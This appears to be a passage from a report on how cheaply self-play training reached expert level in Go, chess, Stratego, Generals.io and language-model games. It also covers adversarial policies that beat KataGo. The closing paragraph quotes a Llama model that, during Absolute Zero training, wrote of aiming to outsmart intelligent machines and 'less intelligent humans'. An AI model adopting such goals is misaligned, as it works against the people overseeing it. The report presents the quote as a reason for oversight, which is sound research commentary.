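The argument also can't be used to predict when low-budget developers would catch up. Fogelson and colleagues note that the gap in a bounded measure usually widens before it narrows, and that leading companies may keep their better algorithms secret. Catching up would then take longer, but it would still happen eventually if shared progress did not stop altogether.

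## Cheaper versions of AlphaZero

In Go and chess, low-budget developers caught up with AlphaZero within a few years. DeepMind had published the method but not its code or trained networks, so the first teams to copy AlphaZero had to work out missing details and pay for a training run about as large as the original. Later developers changed the method and needed far less computing.

### Facebook's copy and the volunteer projects

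*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes Facebook's open-source version of AlphaZero for Go. It used 2,000 V100 GPUs to play games and eight more to update the network. It ran 1,600 simulations per move, twice as many as AlphaZero. The program reached superhuman strength in nine days, and the whole run took about 16 days and 20 million games.

The best evidence of its strength comes from an earlier prototype, which won all 20 games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. The prototype had 50 seconds per move on a single GPU, while the professionals had no time limit. The final version was about 150 Elo points stronger. Tian and colleagues also found that comparing each version only with the one before it inflated the program's ratings, which kept rising during a period when the program had become weaker.

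*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) estimates that ELF OpenGo's final version took about 74 GPU-years of computing, or 650,000 GPU-hours. At $1.56 per GPU-hour, the 2018 price used above for OpenAI Five, that would cost about $1 million, the most a small lab could afford. V100s probably cost more than $1.56 per hour to rent.

Two other projects, Leela Zero for Go and its chess adaptation, Leela Chess Zero, had no such budget and asked the public for help. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (Tanksley and Wunsch, 2019) describes how volunteers downloaded a program that played games on their own computers and sent the results to a central server. After several tens of thousands of games, the server trained a new network. If the new network beat the old one, the volunteers' computers switched to it. Some people contributed without owning a suitable graphics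 card. Leela Zero's instructions, for example, pointed them to a free trial of Google's cloud service.

Leela Chess Zero started in late 2017 and took months to reach a level that AlphaZero had reached in hours. According to Tanksley and Wunsch, it beat its first grandmaster in April 2018 and won a cup for leading chess programs in February 2019. By 2020 it had passed AlphaZero's published strength.

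Leela Zero's progress took years. In 2018, ELF OpenGo's prototype beat it by 980 games to 18. Leela Zero's last networks were stronger than ELF OpenGo at the same number of simulations, but they had twice as many layers, so each simulation took more computation. Leela Zero was also trained partly on games played by ELF OpenGo's networks.

Pooling home computers spreads the cost among many people without reducing the total. It also depends on public goodwill, so a group that wanted to keep its work secret could hardly recruit thousands of volunteers.

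*Artificial Scientific Discovery* (Norelli, 2023) describes OLIVAW, a program that learned Othello, an easier board game, on Google's free cloud machines. Nineteen people lent their accounts, and in 30 days the program played about 50,000 games and reached the level of the best human players. To get more out of each game, it also learned from positions that its search had examined closely but that never occurred on the board.

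### How KataGo saved computing

KataGo, a Go program by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street, made the largest documented saving. It trained for 19 days on about 27 V100s and played 4.2 million games. The run used 1.4 GPU-years, about a fiftieth of ELF OpenGo's total, and would have cost about $19,000 at the same price. KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo with equal numbers of simulations. Wu estimates that it needed about a tenth of Leela Zero's computing.

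One saving came from mixing short and full searches. Each game gives the network only a single win or loss from which to learn to predict results, so it benefits from many games, even slightly worse ones. Its move probabilities, however, improve only if the search is deep enough to correct its first guess. KataGo ran a full search on a random quarter of its moves and a short one on the rest, and it recorded only the fully searched positions for training. With the initial settings of 600 and 100 simulations, the average was

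0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 100 = 225 simulations per move

The same computing therefore produced about 2.7 times as many games as 600 simulations on every move would have. It produced a third fewer recorded positions, because each took 900 simulations on average (225/0.25) instead of 600.

Another change was to have KataGo's network also predict the final score, the opponent's next move, and which player would own each of the board's 361 points. After a loss, AlphaZero's network learns that the position was bad but not which part of the board caused the loss. If KataGo's network misjudged who would own one corner, the correction applied directly to that corner. The extra predictions required almost no extra computation, because the games already contained the answers.

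Pooling helped KataGo's network use information from the whole board. Ordinary layers work on patches of 3 × 3 points, so information needs about 18 of them to cross a Go board. Pooling layers calculate averages and maximums over the whole board and feed them back to every point at once.

Finally, KataGo made sure that its search gave unlikely moves a fair trial. A move with probability P (including the random noise added for exploration) received at least

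√(2 × P × N)

simulations, where N is the total so far. With P = 0.02 and N = 600, that is about five. If the move still looked bad, KataGo removed the forced simulations from the training data so that the network would not learn to play it.

Wu measured the effect of each change by leaving it out of a training run of about two days. The last column gives the approximate factor by which training took longer without that change.

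| Change left out | Elo | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,329 | 1.00 |
| Mixed short and full searches | 1,242 | 1.37 |
| Forced trials, removed from training data | 1,276 | 1.25 |
| Pooling over the whole board | 1,153 | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1,255 | 1.30 |
| Predicting ownership and score | 1,139 | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1,168 | 1.55 |

The factors multiply to about 9.1. The first four changes do not depend on the rules of Go and account for a factor of about 3.6, which is a better guide to what a group working on another problem might save. Wu thinks 9.1 is too low, because several changes were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended.

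The rest of the fiftyfold reduction in computing is harder to attribute. KataGo played about a fifth as many games as ELF OpenGo and averaged at most 400 simulations per move, compared with ELF OpenGo's 1,600. It also started with a small network and enlarged it three times. Wu measures the computing needed for one evaluation as the number of blocks times the square of their width. By that measure, the first network needed about a twenty-fourth as much as the last. Wu attributes some of the remaining difference to engineering.

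KataGo needed relatively little computing to reach superhuman strength, but much more to improve further. By 2022, training its strongest network had taken at least 15,881 V100 GPU-days, about 31 times as much as the 2019 run. Volunteers have continued the training since, and KataGo's website announced another very strong network in April 2026. Anyone can download and use these networks without paying to train them.

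Small games may not need a tree search during training. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, trained agents that looked just one move ahead and learned from the value of the best position they could reach. In Connect Four, this takes at most seven evaluations per move. On Connect Four and a small Hex board, the agents judged positions more accurately than the researchers' version of AlphaZero and played competitively with much less computation. In preliminary tests on Othello and 9 × 9 Go, using the agents' position estimates improved an existing AlphaZero-style program. Boige and colleagues still found search valuable for choosing moves during play.

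### Chess on one machine

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Bertil Braun, September 2026) reports the cheapest strong chess result so far. Braun trained a network of 6.32 million parameters on one machine with eight RTX 4070 SUPER gaming cards. The table compares this run with the two Go programs, using the 2018 price for Go and the actual rental cost for chess.

| | ELF OpenGo | KataGo, 2019 | Chess, 2026 |
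|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 2,008 V100s | About 27 V100s | 8 gaming cards |
| GPU-hours | 650,000 | 12,300 | 480 |
| Games | 20 million | 4.2 million | 3.25 million |
| Cost | $1 million | $19,000 | $43 |

Part of the last drop comes from cheaper hardware. The machine cost $0.72 an hour, or nine cents per GPU. At $1.56 per GPU-hour, the same run would have cost about $750. Chess also needs less computing than Go, so AlphaZero's chess run is the fairer comparison. Braun estimates that the new run used about 100 billion simulations. The method used above for AlphaZero gives about 8 × 10⁸ operations per evaluation for the final network, so the run used at most about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is less than a hundredth of the 10²² estimated for AlphaZero, though the new program is probably weaker.

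Braun borrowed several of KataGo's ideas, including pooling and a network that grows during training, but mixing short and full searches did not work in chess. Chess games are shorter than Go games, so each game result already takes little compute. The short searches took 43% of the simulations, and the extra games did not appear to make up for the positions left out of training.

Other attempts to save computing harmed training. In one earlier run, Braun excluded the ends of very long games from training and searched them less deeply. The program then failed to convert winning positions, and up to 32% of its games reached the maximum length without a result. An automatic rule once replaced the current network with one about 270 Elo points weaker. The $43 excludes all such experiments, so it is the cost of repeating a known method, as the cost of Rerun was for OpenAI Five.

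### Paying at the time of use

The finished chess network can be a weak player or a very strong one, depending on how many simulations it runs before each move.

| Simulations per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Without search, the network plays like an ordinary club player. At 100,000 simulations, it is rated well above any human champion, although ratings based on matches against Stockfish are not strictly comparable with human ones. Training compute is the same in every row, so a rule based only on training compute would treat all five players alike.

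The extra search is cheap for anyone who needs only a few games. Braun estimates that running 100,000 simulations for a move takes less than five seconds on one card. If each side makes 52 moves, the program searches for at most 260 seconds per game, which costs about two-thirds of a cent at nine cents an hour. It would have to play more than 6,000 games before the search cost as much as the training.

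Search cannot fully replace training, however. Braun also trained a network with about a thirteenth of the parameters to imitate the stronger player's results. With 100,000 simulations per move, it reached 2,873, less than the larger network reached with 1,000 simulations. Search also requires exact rules for predicting the result of each move. Chess has such rules, but an agent in a less predictable situation might have to act on the network's output without searching.

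### Beating a superhuman program cheaply

A group that wants to defeat a superhuman program may not need to train another one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained agents solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo. These adversaries played against KataGo instead of themselves. While searching, they could use KataGo's network to predict its replies, but they had no access to its parameters.

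The first adversary took 20.4 V100 GPU-days to train, 0.13% of KataGo's total, and would have cost less than $800 at the 2018 price. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, by getting KataGo to end the game too early. A simple rule against early passing stopped this completely.

Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against KataGo with that rule in place. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. Its training took 1,206 GPU-days, or 7.6% of KataGo's total, and would have cost about $45,000, which is too much for an individual but well within a small lab's budget. The adversary won 94% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, far more than KataGo needs to play at a superhuman level. Extending the training to 14% of KataGo's total raised the win rate to about 96%. Even when KataGo used 10 million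 simulations per move, which can take over an hour for each move, the adversary won 72% of 50 games.

The adversary loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by exploiting a particular weakness, so an Elo rating based on those games would not predict its results against anyone else. When Wang and colleagues tried it unchanged on other programs, it won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

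Finding the weakness took thousands of GPU-days, but people could then exploit it without a computer's help. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. Other people used it to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and other programs.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions of this kind. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after another 1,155 GPU-days of training it won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a vision transformer, which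 does not build up its representation of the board from small patches.

None of the defences withstood newly trained adversaries. The table shows some of the results, with each attack's training compute as a share of the defending program's.

| Defence | Attack's share of compute | Simulations by defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Under 5% | 512 | 81% |
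| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |

The 91% came from a new attack in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. Most of the other successful attacks were variations on the ring, which human players can easily learn to avoid. The transformer was also vulnerable to the ring, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is at fault, because a program that meets only opponents that play as it does may never have to learn about such positions.

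The defences did increase the compute needed for an attack. Against the program that had been through nine rounds, raising the number of simulations from 256 to 1,024 multiplied the attacker's training compute by slightly more than four. Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might eventually make exploiting KataGo take a prohibitive amount of compute. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which takes more compute and, in AlphaStar's case, still left weaknesses.

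By practising against a copy of a strong system, a small group may be able to find its weaknesses and beat it for a fraction of what it cost to train. But any system the group trains cheaply through self-play is likely to have similar weaknesses, and an opponent with a copy could look for them in the same way.

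## Stratego and Generals.io on a few GPUs

Self-play is harder in games with hidden information than in chess or Go, where players can see the whole board. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which mastered two large games of this kind, cost millions of dollars to train. Since 2025, a team of six researchers has reached superhuman play in the board game Stratego with 16 GPUs, and a team of three has done the same in the online strategy game Generals.io with four GPUs.

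### Why hidden information makes learning harder

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10 × 10 board and tries to capture the opponent's Flag. Players see where the opposing pieces stand but not what they are. When one piece attacks another, both players learn what the two pieces are, and the lower-ranked one leaves the board.

Suppose a player moves an unknown piece next to the opponent's Colonel (rank 8). The piece is either the Marshal (rank 10), which would beat the Colonel, or a Scout (rank 2), which would lose to it. Count a Colonel as worth four points and a Scout as worth one. If the unknown piece is the Marshal in a share m of such cases, the opponent's average gain from attacking it is

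(1 − m) × 1 − m × 4 = 1 − 5m

If m is above 0.2, attacking loses points on average, so the opponent should retreat and the Scout's bluff succeeds. Below 0.2, the opponent should attack, and the player loses the Scout. The value of the Scout's move therefore depends on what the player would have done with the Marshal. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) say this kind of dependence is the main reason such games are difficult for AI. In chess, by contrast, a program can judge a move by the position it leads to.

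Bluffing can also make self-play cycle through the same strategies, as in StarCraft II. While bluffs succeed, the program learns to bluff more often. Its opponent, a copy of itself, then learns to attack, so the program stops bluffing and the opponent learns to retreat again. Good play requires a stable mixture of honest moves and bluffs.

Search is harder too. The strongest poker programs keep track of every hand a player might hold, which is feasible because Texas hold'em has only 1,326 of them. The number of ways to arrange one side's pieces in Stratego is

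40! / (8! × 6! × 5! × 4! × 4! × 4! × 3! × 2!) ≈ 1.4 × 10³³

where the numbers below the line account for identical pieces, such as the eight Scouts and six Bombs.

### DeepNash, the expensive first attempt

DeepMind's DeepNash was the first program to play Stratego at the level of human experts. It used no tree search. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe how they kept it from going round in circles. During training, they changed the rewards so that a player paid a penalty for departing from a reference strategy:

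modified reward = reward − η × log(p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is the player's probability of choosing action a, q(a) is the reference strategy's probability, and η sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is added to the opponent's reward, which keeps the game zero-sum. In simple games, learning with these modified rewards provably converges to one pair of strategies. That pair becomes the new reference, and the process repeats.

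The paper demonstrates this with matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other if they differ, so the best strategy is to show each side half the time. With η = 0.2 and a reference of 99.9% heads for both, the first stage settles at about 90% heads for one player and 26% for the other. Repeating the process brings both towards 50%.

DeepNash trained on 1,024 TPU nodes, of which 768 updated the network and 256 played games. It trained for 7.21 million steps with 768 games each, or 5.5 billion games. DeepNash learned to bluff. In one online game, it chased a Colonel with a Scout as though the Scout were the Marshal. The opponent attacked the supposed Marshal with the Spy, a weak piece that can defeat the Marshal, and lost the Spy.

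In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon and took third place in its rankings. Sokota and colleagues consider this weak evidence. Most players had left Gravon by then, and its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also did not know that they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

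DeepNash's training cost is uncertain. One of its developers told Sokota and colleagues from memory that training took two to three months on third-generation TPUs. The group estimates that this would cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices, which works out to about $2 per node-hour. The estimate would be too low if each node was a board with several chips.

### How Ataraxos learns

Ataraxos, the Stratego program by Sokota and colleagues, has one network that arranges the pieces before the game, one that chooses moves and one that predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. The first two learn together through self-play, starting from random parameters and using no human games.

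The move network learns by a policy gradient with the same limit on changes in probability that OpenAI Five used. From the quantity that OpenAI Five maximised, Ataraxos subtracts two penalties:

0.1 × D(new, old) + α × D(new, random)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also used to keep AlphaStar close to human play. The first penalty discourages large changes from the strategy that played the games. The second discourages the network from moving far from random play, so it keeps trying different moves and remains hard to predict.

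Both the pull towards random play and the size of the updates shrink during training. In round n, the weight of the pull is

α = 0.05 / n^0.3

and the learning rate is 0.5 / n^1.1, kept between 0.0001 and 0.000005. The run had about 42,000 rounds, over which α fell from 0.05 to 0.002 and the learning rate from its upper limit to its lower one. Both ended at less than a twentieth or about a twentieth of their starting values. Large steps are safe early on because the strong pull prevents the strategies from circling. Later, a weaker pull lets the network play more precisely, but only small steps keep it stable.

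Ataraxos remained weaker than it could have been when the researchers reduced the pull too slowly. When they reduced it too quickly, Ataraxos improved fast at first, but then became predictable, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit.

Ataraxos also learns only from moves that turned out much better or worse than expected, discarding at least three-quarters of the moves it plays in training. This made each round about 2.5 times as fast and, to the researchers' surprise, increased how much the program learned from each game.

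### Guessing the hidden pieces

The third network learns to predict the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces from self-play games, where those identities are known. It predicts them one at a time, using its earlier predictions, so it does not assign the opponent two Marshals.

Before each move in a match, Ataraxos runs a search.

1. The guessing network produces a set of plausible arrangements of the opponent's pieces.
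2. For every legal move, the program plays the game forward from these arrangements for 40 moves, with the move network playing both sides. It does this 1,000 times in all.
3. The program averages the move network's estimates of the resulting positions, which gives each legal move a value between −1 and +1.
4. It adjusts the move network's probabilities towards the better moves and picks one at random with the new probabilities.

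If v is a move's value, p the move network's probability and u the probability under random play, the new probability is proportional to

(e^v × u^0.002 × p^0.02)^(1/0.022)

If two moves have equal p and equal u, and the search values one of them 0.02 higher, the odds in that move's favour become e^(0.02/0.022), or about 2.5 to 1, and its share rises from 50% to 71%. The other move still gets 29%, which keeps the program unpredictable.

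Sokota and colleagues tested several versions of this search.

| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2,095 |
| Full search | 2,218 |
| Search with hidden pieces guessed as if the opponent played at random | 2,148 |
| Search that ignores the move network's probabilities | 1,733 |

The full search adds only 123 Elo points, while 100 simulations per move added about 800 to Bertil Braun's chess program. The researchers warn that the randomness of good Stratego play can compress Elo differences. Still, most of Ataraxos's strength seems to come from training. Search can also weaken play, as the last row shows. Without the network's probabilities, it exploits peculiarities of the move network that other opponents do not share.

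### The match and the price

Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026) reports that Ataraxos played 20 games in July 2025 against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion with more major titles than any other Stratego player. Ataraxos won 15, lost one and drew four. Niemeijer had three weeks for the match, knew that the program would not adapt to his play and earned a bonus for every win or draw. At the world championship that August, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

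The 20 games against Niemeijer are much stronger evidence than DeepNash's ranking, because Niemeijer could look for weaknesses and try them again. But 20 games is a short search compared with the 1,206 GPU-days used to train the adversary that beat KataGo. A program trained specifically to defeat Ataraxos might still beat it.

Training used 16 H100s (Nvidia data-centre GPUs) for a week and another four for four days to train the guessing network:

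16 × 7 × 24 + 4 × 4 × 24 = 3,072 GPU-hours

The researchers put the price at less than $8,000 in 2025 (about $2.60 per GPU-hour), which is within an individual's $10,000 budget. The next table compares the two Stratego programs. Its counts of games and examples exclude the training of Ataraxos's guessing network.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes | 16 H100s, then 4 |
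| Time | 2–3 months | 7 days, then 4 |
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training examples | 5–10 trillion | About 50 billion |
| Cost at 2025 prices | $3–4.5 million | Under $8,000 |

Sokota and colleagues calculate that the self-play run cost about 1/500 as much as DeepNash's. The $8,000 covers the final system but not the experiments needed to design it. Ataraxos takes about 1.26 seconds per move on one H100, so a thousand moves would cost less than a dollar.

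The method also worked in other games with hidden information. In Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces a side, the final program took about 1,200 GPU-hours to train, or roughly $3,000 at the same price. It beat three of the four top-ranked players over series of 50 games. For Hanabi, a cooperative card game, each version took three days on a single GPU and set a new record. The low cost therefore probably doesn't depend on something peculiar to Stratego.

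### Plain self-play in Generals.io

Generals.io is closer to StarCraft II. Two players move armies around a grid of up to 23 × 23 cells, and the first to capture the other's base, called the general, wins. Players see only their own cells and those next to them, but a public scoreboard shows each side's total land and army. Both move at the same time, once every half second.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent only against its current version, without a league, earlier versions as opponents or human games. The only reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The best earlier learning agent, by two of the same researchers, had imitated expert games, received extra rewards for gaining land and armies, and trained in a group of three.

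At the beginning of training, the new agent would almost never have found the enemy general on a full-size map by making random moves, so it would have gotten no useful signal from wins and losses. The researchers therefore first placed the generals two to six cells apart and increased the distance in four further steps. The agent moved to the next step when it won at least 60% of its games against an opponent that moved at random.

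Training took seven days on four H200s, or 672 GPU-hours. At the price of $2.60 per GPU-hour used for Ataraxos, this would cost about $1,750, though the H200 is a newer version of the H100 and usually costs more to rent. The finished agent ran on a laptop without a GPU and needed about 32 milliseconds per move.

The agent competed in the game's public ranking for two months and placed first in all ten weekly tables. It won 946 of its 1,147 rated games. Its record was 189–67 against Mithraaaa, whom the community considers the best player of all time, and 32–18 against shimatetsu, who reached the same top rating. These records correspond to Elo leads of about 180 and 100 points, so the agent is clearly stronger than both players, though they still beat it regularly.

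The first-place ranking also holds when Straka and colleagues recompute the ratings from all 173,776 ranked games in those months. It is less certain when the ratings reflect only the last ten or so games, and the researchers estimate a 25% chance that another player was then rated at least as high.

### Which parts of the method mattered

Straka and colleagues tested several parts of the design separately. The simplest was averaging the network's parameters. After every round, they updated a second set:

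new average = 0.999 × old average + 0.001 × current parameters

The average covers roughly the last thousand rounds. After the first few thousand rounds, it beat the current network at every test point, by a mean of 65 Elo overall and by 32 at the end. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that it preserves skills against opponents the current network no longer meets. If so, averaging provides some of the benefit of a league with almost no extra computation.

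Discarding uninformative moves, as in Ataraxos, also helped. In 24-hour runs on one GPU, agents that learned from the most informative quarter, half or three-quarters of their moves finished 150 to 250 Elo above those that used all their moves. The whole gain came from faster rounds, since the agents learned about equally fast per simulated turn. Sokota and colleagues, by contrast, found that discarding moves also improved learning per game. Results varied most when agents kept only a quarter of their moves, the setting used for the final agent. Three of the five runs at that setting beat all the others in the test, but one finished below every run that used all moves.

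Extra rewards for land and armies still save computing in short runs. Agents that received them led agents without them by about 150 Elo after 24 hours of training and 90 after 48. The final agent trained for much longer, and the researchers expect the gap to keep narrowing. A group that can train for only a day or two would therefore do better with hand-designed rewards.

Straka and colleagues list 3,550 GPU-hours for the final agent and the tests together, so the final agent used about a fifth of the total and the tests used the rest. At $2.60 per GPU-hour, the total comes to about $9,200, excluding earlier development runs.

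The agent's success shows that training a strong Generals.io player does not require a league. A league might still have helped, since none of these tests compared one with plain self-play. Plain self-play also might not work in StarCraft II, where AlphaStar's agents did very poorly without human games.

Other evidence supports the simpler approach in two-player games. A 2026 study by Max Rudolph and others, cited by Straka and colleagues, found that carefully tuned policy gradients matched or beat specialised game-theory algorithms on standard test games. Researchers had long assumed that the game-theory algorithms would clearly beat ordinary policy gradients when players have hidden information, according to MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*. Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent extend the 2026 finding to much larger games.

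### Where the savings came from

Part of the saving came from running the simulator on the GPU instead of on CPUs, which had accounted for about 30% of OpenAI Five's spending. Both new teams wrote simulators that run thousands of games at once on the same GPU as the network. The Ataraxos simulator also saves memory by reconstructing past positions as needed for training instead of storing them all.

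Straka and colleagues measured the speed of their simulator with random moves.

| Simulator | Game turns per second |
|---|---|
| Earlier version, 64-thread CPU machine | 8,800 |
| New version, same machine | 684,000 |
| New version, one H200 | 42.8 million |

Better software made the simulator 78 times as fast, and the GPU made it another 63 times as fast, for a combined speedup of about 4,900 times. The cost of training did not fall by the same factor. The final run simulated about 41 billion turns, which would have taken the earlier simulator 54 days on its CPU machine but would take one H200 16 minutes at top speed. The run took a week on four GPUs, so almost all of that time went to running and training the network, and an even faster simulator would save almost nothing.

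The best-documented saving for Stratego is in the number of games. Ataraxos used about 1/34 as many as DeepNash and became a stronger player. If the total cost fell by a factor of 500, the other changes together cut the cost per game by a factor of about 15 (500/34).

Newer chips probably explain much of that factor of 15, but Sokota and colleagues did not measure the chips' effect. An H100 has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations a second, eight times that of a third-generation TPU chip. If a DeepNash node was one chip at $2 an hour, the H100 provides about six times as much arithmetic per dollar. The faster simulator, the selective training and differences between the networks would then account for the remaining factor of two or three. This split is a guess, because it relies on peak speeds and a developer's memory of how long DeepNash trained.

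The effect of simpler rules is even harder to estimate. The Generals.io agent used 672 GPU-hours and AlphaStar's league about 1.6 million chip-hours, but neither team trained an agent on the other's game. An agent in Generals.io chooses among at most 4,761 actions (23 × 23 cells with nine options each), compared with about 10²⁶ in StarCraft II, so much of the difference in compute may come from the game rather than the method.

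Simple rules also make fast simulators possible. Straka and colleagues could rewrite all of Generals.io to run on a GPU. They checked their version by replaying 10,000 recorded games, and every cell matched the original after every turn. Doing the same for Dota 2, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of game logic, would be a far larger project. Sokota and colleagues describe a similar limit on their own method, which they consider practical for problems where people can build "fast, accurate simulators".

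## Self-play with language models

Unlike AlphaZero and Ataraxos, which started from random parameters, a pretrained language model starts self-play with broad knowledge of language, mathematics and code from its training on an enormous amount of text. It receives the state of a game as text and writes its move as text, usually after some written reasoning, so the same model can play any game that can be described in words. Most researchers who train language models this way mainly want to know whether self-play improves the model's reasoning on other problems.

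### The cost of a move

A language model writes in tokens of about four characters each. Generating one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes self-play in simple text games with several models, including Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters and comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. Answers in stable training were about 1,300 to 1,500 characters long, or some 350 tokens. For a model of that size, one move takes about

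350 tokens × 4 × 10⁹ parameters × 2 ≈ 2.8 × 10¹² FLOP

One evaluation by AlphaZero's chess network took about 3 × 10⁹ FLOP, so choosing a move with that network alone, without search, took about 1/900 of the computation that the language model needs for a move in tic-tac-toe. A full search with 800 simulations took 2.4 × 10¹² FLOP, about as much as the language model's move. A nine-move game of tic-tac-toe takes the language model about 2.5 × 10¹³ FLOP, not counting the computation for processing the text before each move. About 640 such games would use as much computation as Jones's small networks needed to learn perfect play on a 9 × 9 Hex board.

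Counting only arithmetic also understates the hardware needed. A model writes one token at a time, and the chip must fetch the parameters from memory for each one, so much of its capacity for arithmetic stays idle. Meta's experiment in software repair, *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), used 448 GPUs to generate text and only 64 to train on it, although training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it.

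### Three simple games

SPIRAL trained a language model on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny form of poker) and a negotiation over resources. The same model played both sides, with its role given in the prompt. It learned by a policy gradient, and its only reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

The two roles are not equally easy, because whoever moves first in tic-tac-toe has an advantage. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average b of the results R for each role in each game:

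new b = 0.95 × old b + 0.05 × R

The model learns from R − b, the result of a game minus that player's average result. If the first player averages 0.4 and the second −0.4, a draw counts as −0.4 for the first player and +0.4 for the second. Without these separate averages, training collapsed. Within 200 steps, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only its move, and its score on mathematics tests fell from 35% to 12%.

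With the averages, 400 training steps on eight H100s took 16 to 28 hours. The table gives mean scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. For comparison, the researchers trained each model to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play | GPU-hours of self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 | 200 |
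| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 224 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 128 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 128 |

The large gains all came from base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has had that training, gained only 2.0 points. A 7-billion-parameter model already trained to reason rose from 60.4 to 61.8, but it got worse when trained to imitate the games.

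Some of what the base models learned from self-play may therefore be what ordinary instruction training would have taught them. The game results also suggest this. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, the base model had an average win rate of 18.7% across six games. After self-play its average was 59.5%, but an instruction-trained model without SPIRAL training averaged 57.6%.

The choice of opponent mattered. Training against an opponent that moved at random brought no improvement, which counts against the idea that any reward would have raised the scores. Against a fixed Gemini model, the learner's win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores soon levelled off. Self-play did better because the opponent kept improving, though Liu and colleagues report that the gains from self-play also began to flatten in long runs.

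To explain the transfer, the researchers had GPT-4.1 look for habits of reasoning in 290 game transcripts and 46,792 mathematics solutions. GPT-4.1 found that, late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but 28% of the solutions. The training contained no mathematics problems, so the games must have changed how the model approached mathematics. The analysis does not establish that these particular habits raised the scores.

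### Tasks that a model sets itself

A language model can invent problems and try to solve them instead of playing a game. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the problems are short Python programs. The model has to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. A computer runs the code to check each answer, so nobody has to supply solutions.

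The model in its role as proposer should set problems that are hard but not impossible. If the solver succeeds in a share s of its attempts, the proposer receives 1 − s, or nothing if all the attempts succeed or all fail. Suppose the solver makes eight attempts, each with a probability p of success. The proposer's expected reward is then

1 − p − (1 − p)⁸

The proposer's expected reward is 0.50 for a problem that the solver gets right 50% of the time and 0.65 at 26%, but only 0.29 at 5%, because all eight attempts will probably fail. The proposer does best with problems that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time, so the best problems to propose become harder as the solver improves.

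The average gain on coding and mathematics tests grew with the size of the base model, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. All three were Qwen models specialised in code. The 7-billion model scored 50.4, 1.8 points more than the best comparable model trained on problems collected by people.

Other comparisons are less favourable to Absolute Zero. It raised a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 39.8 to 46.8, but Alibaba's instruction-trained version scored 46.7. With Llama-3.1-8B, it added 3.2 points, while training on human-collected mathematics problems added 4.5.

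The Llama model also produced some worrying text, in one case writing that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". A single passage from a weak model is poor evidence of a lasting goal. But the rewards depended on correct answers, suitable problems and proper formatting, so they did not discourage such reasoning, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that this kind of training still needs human oversight.

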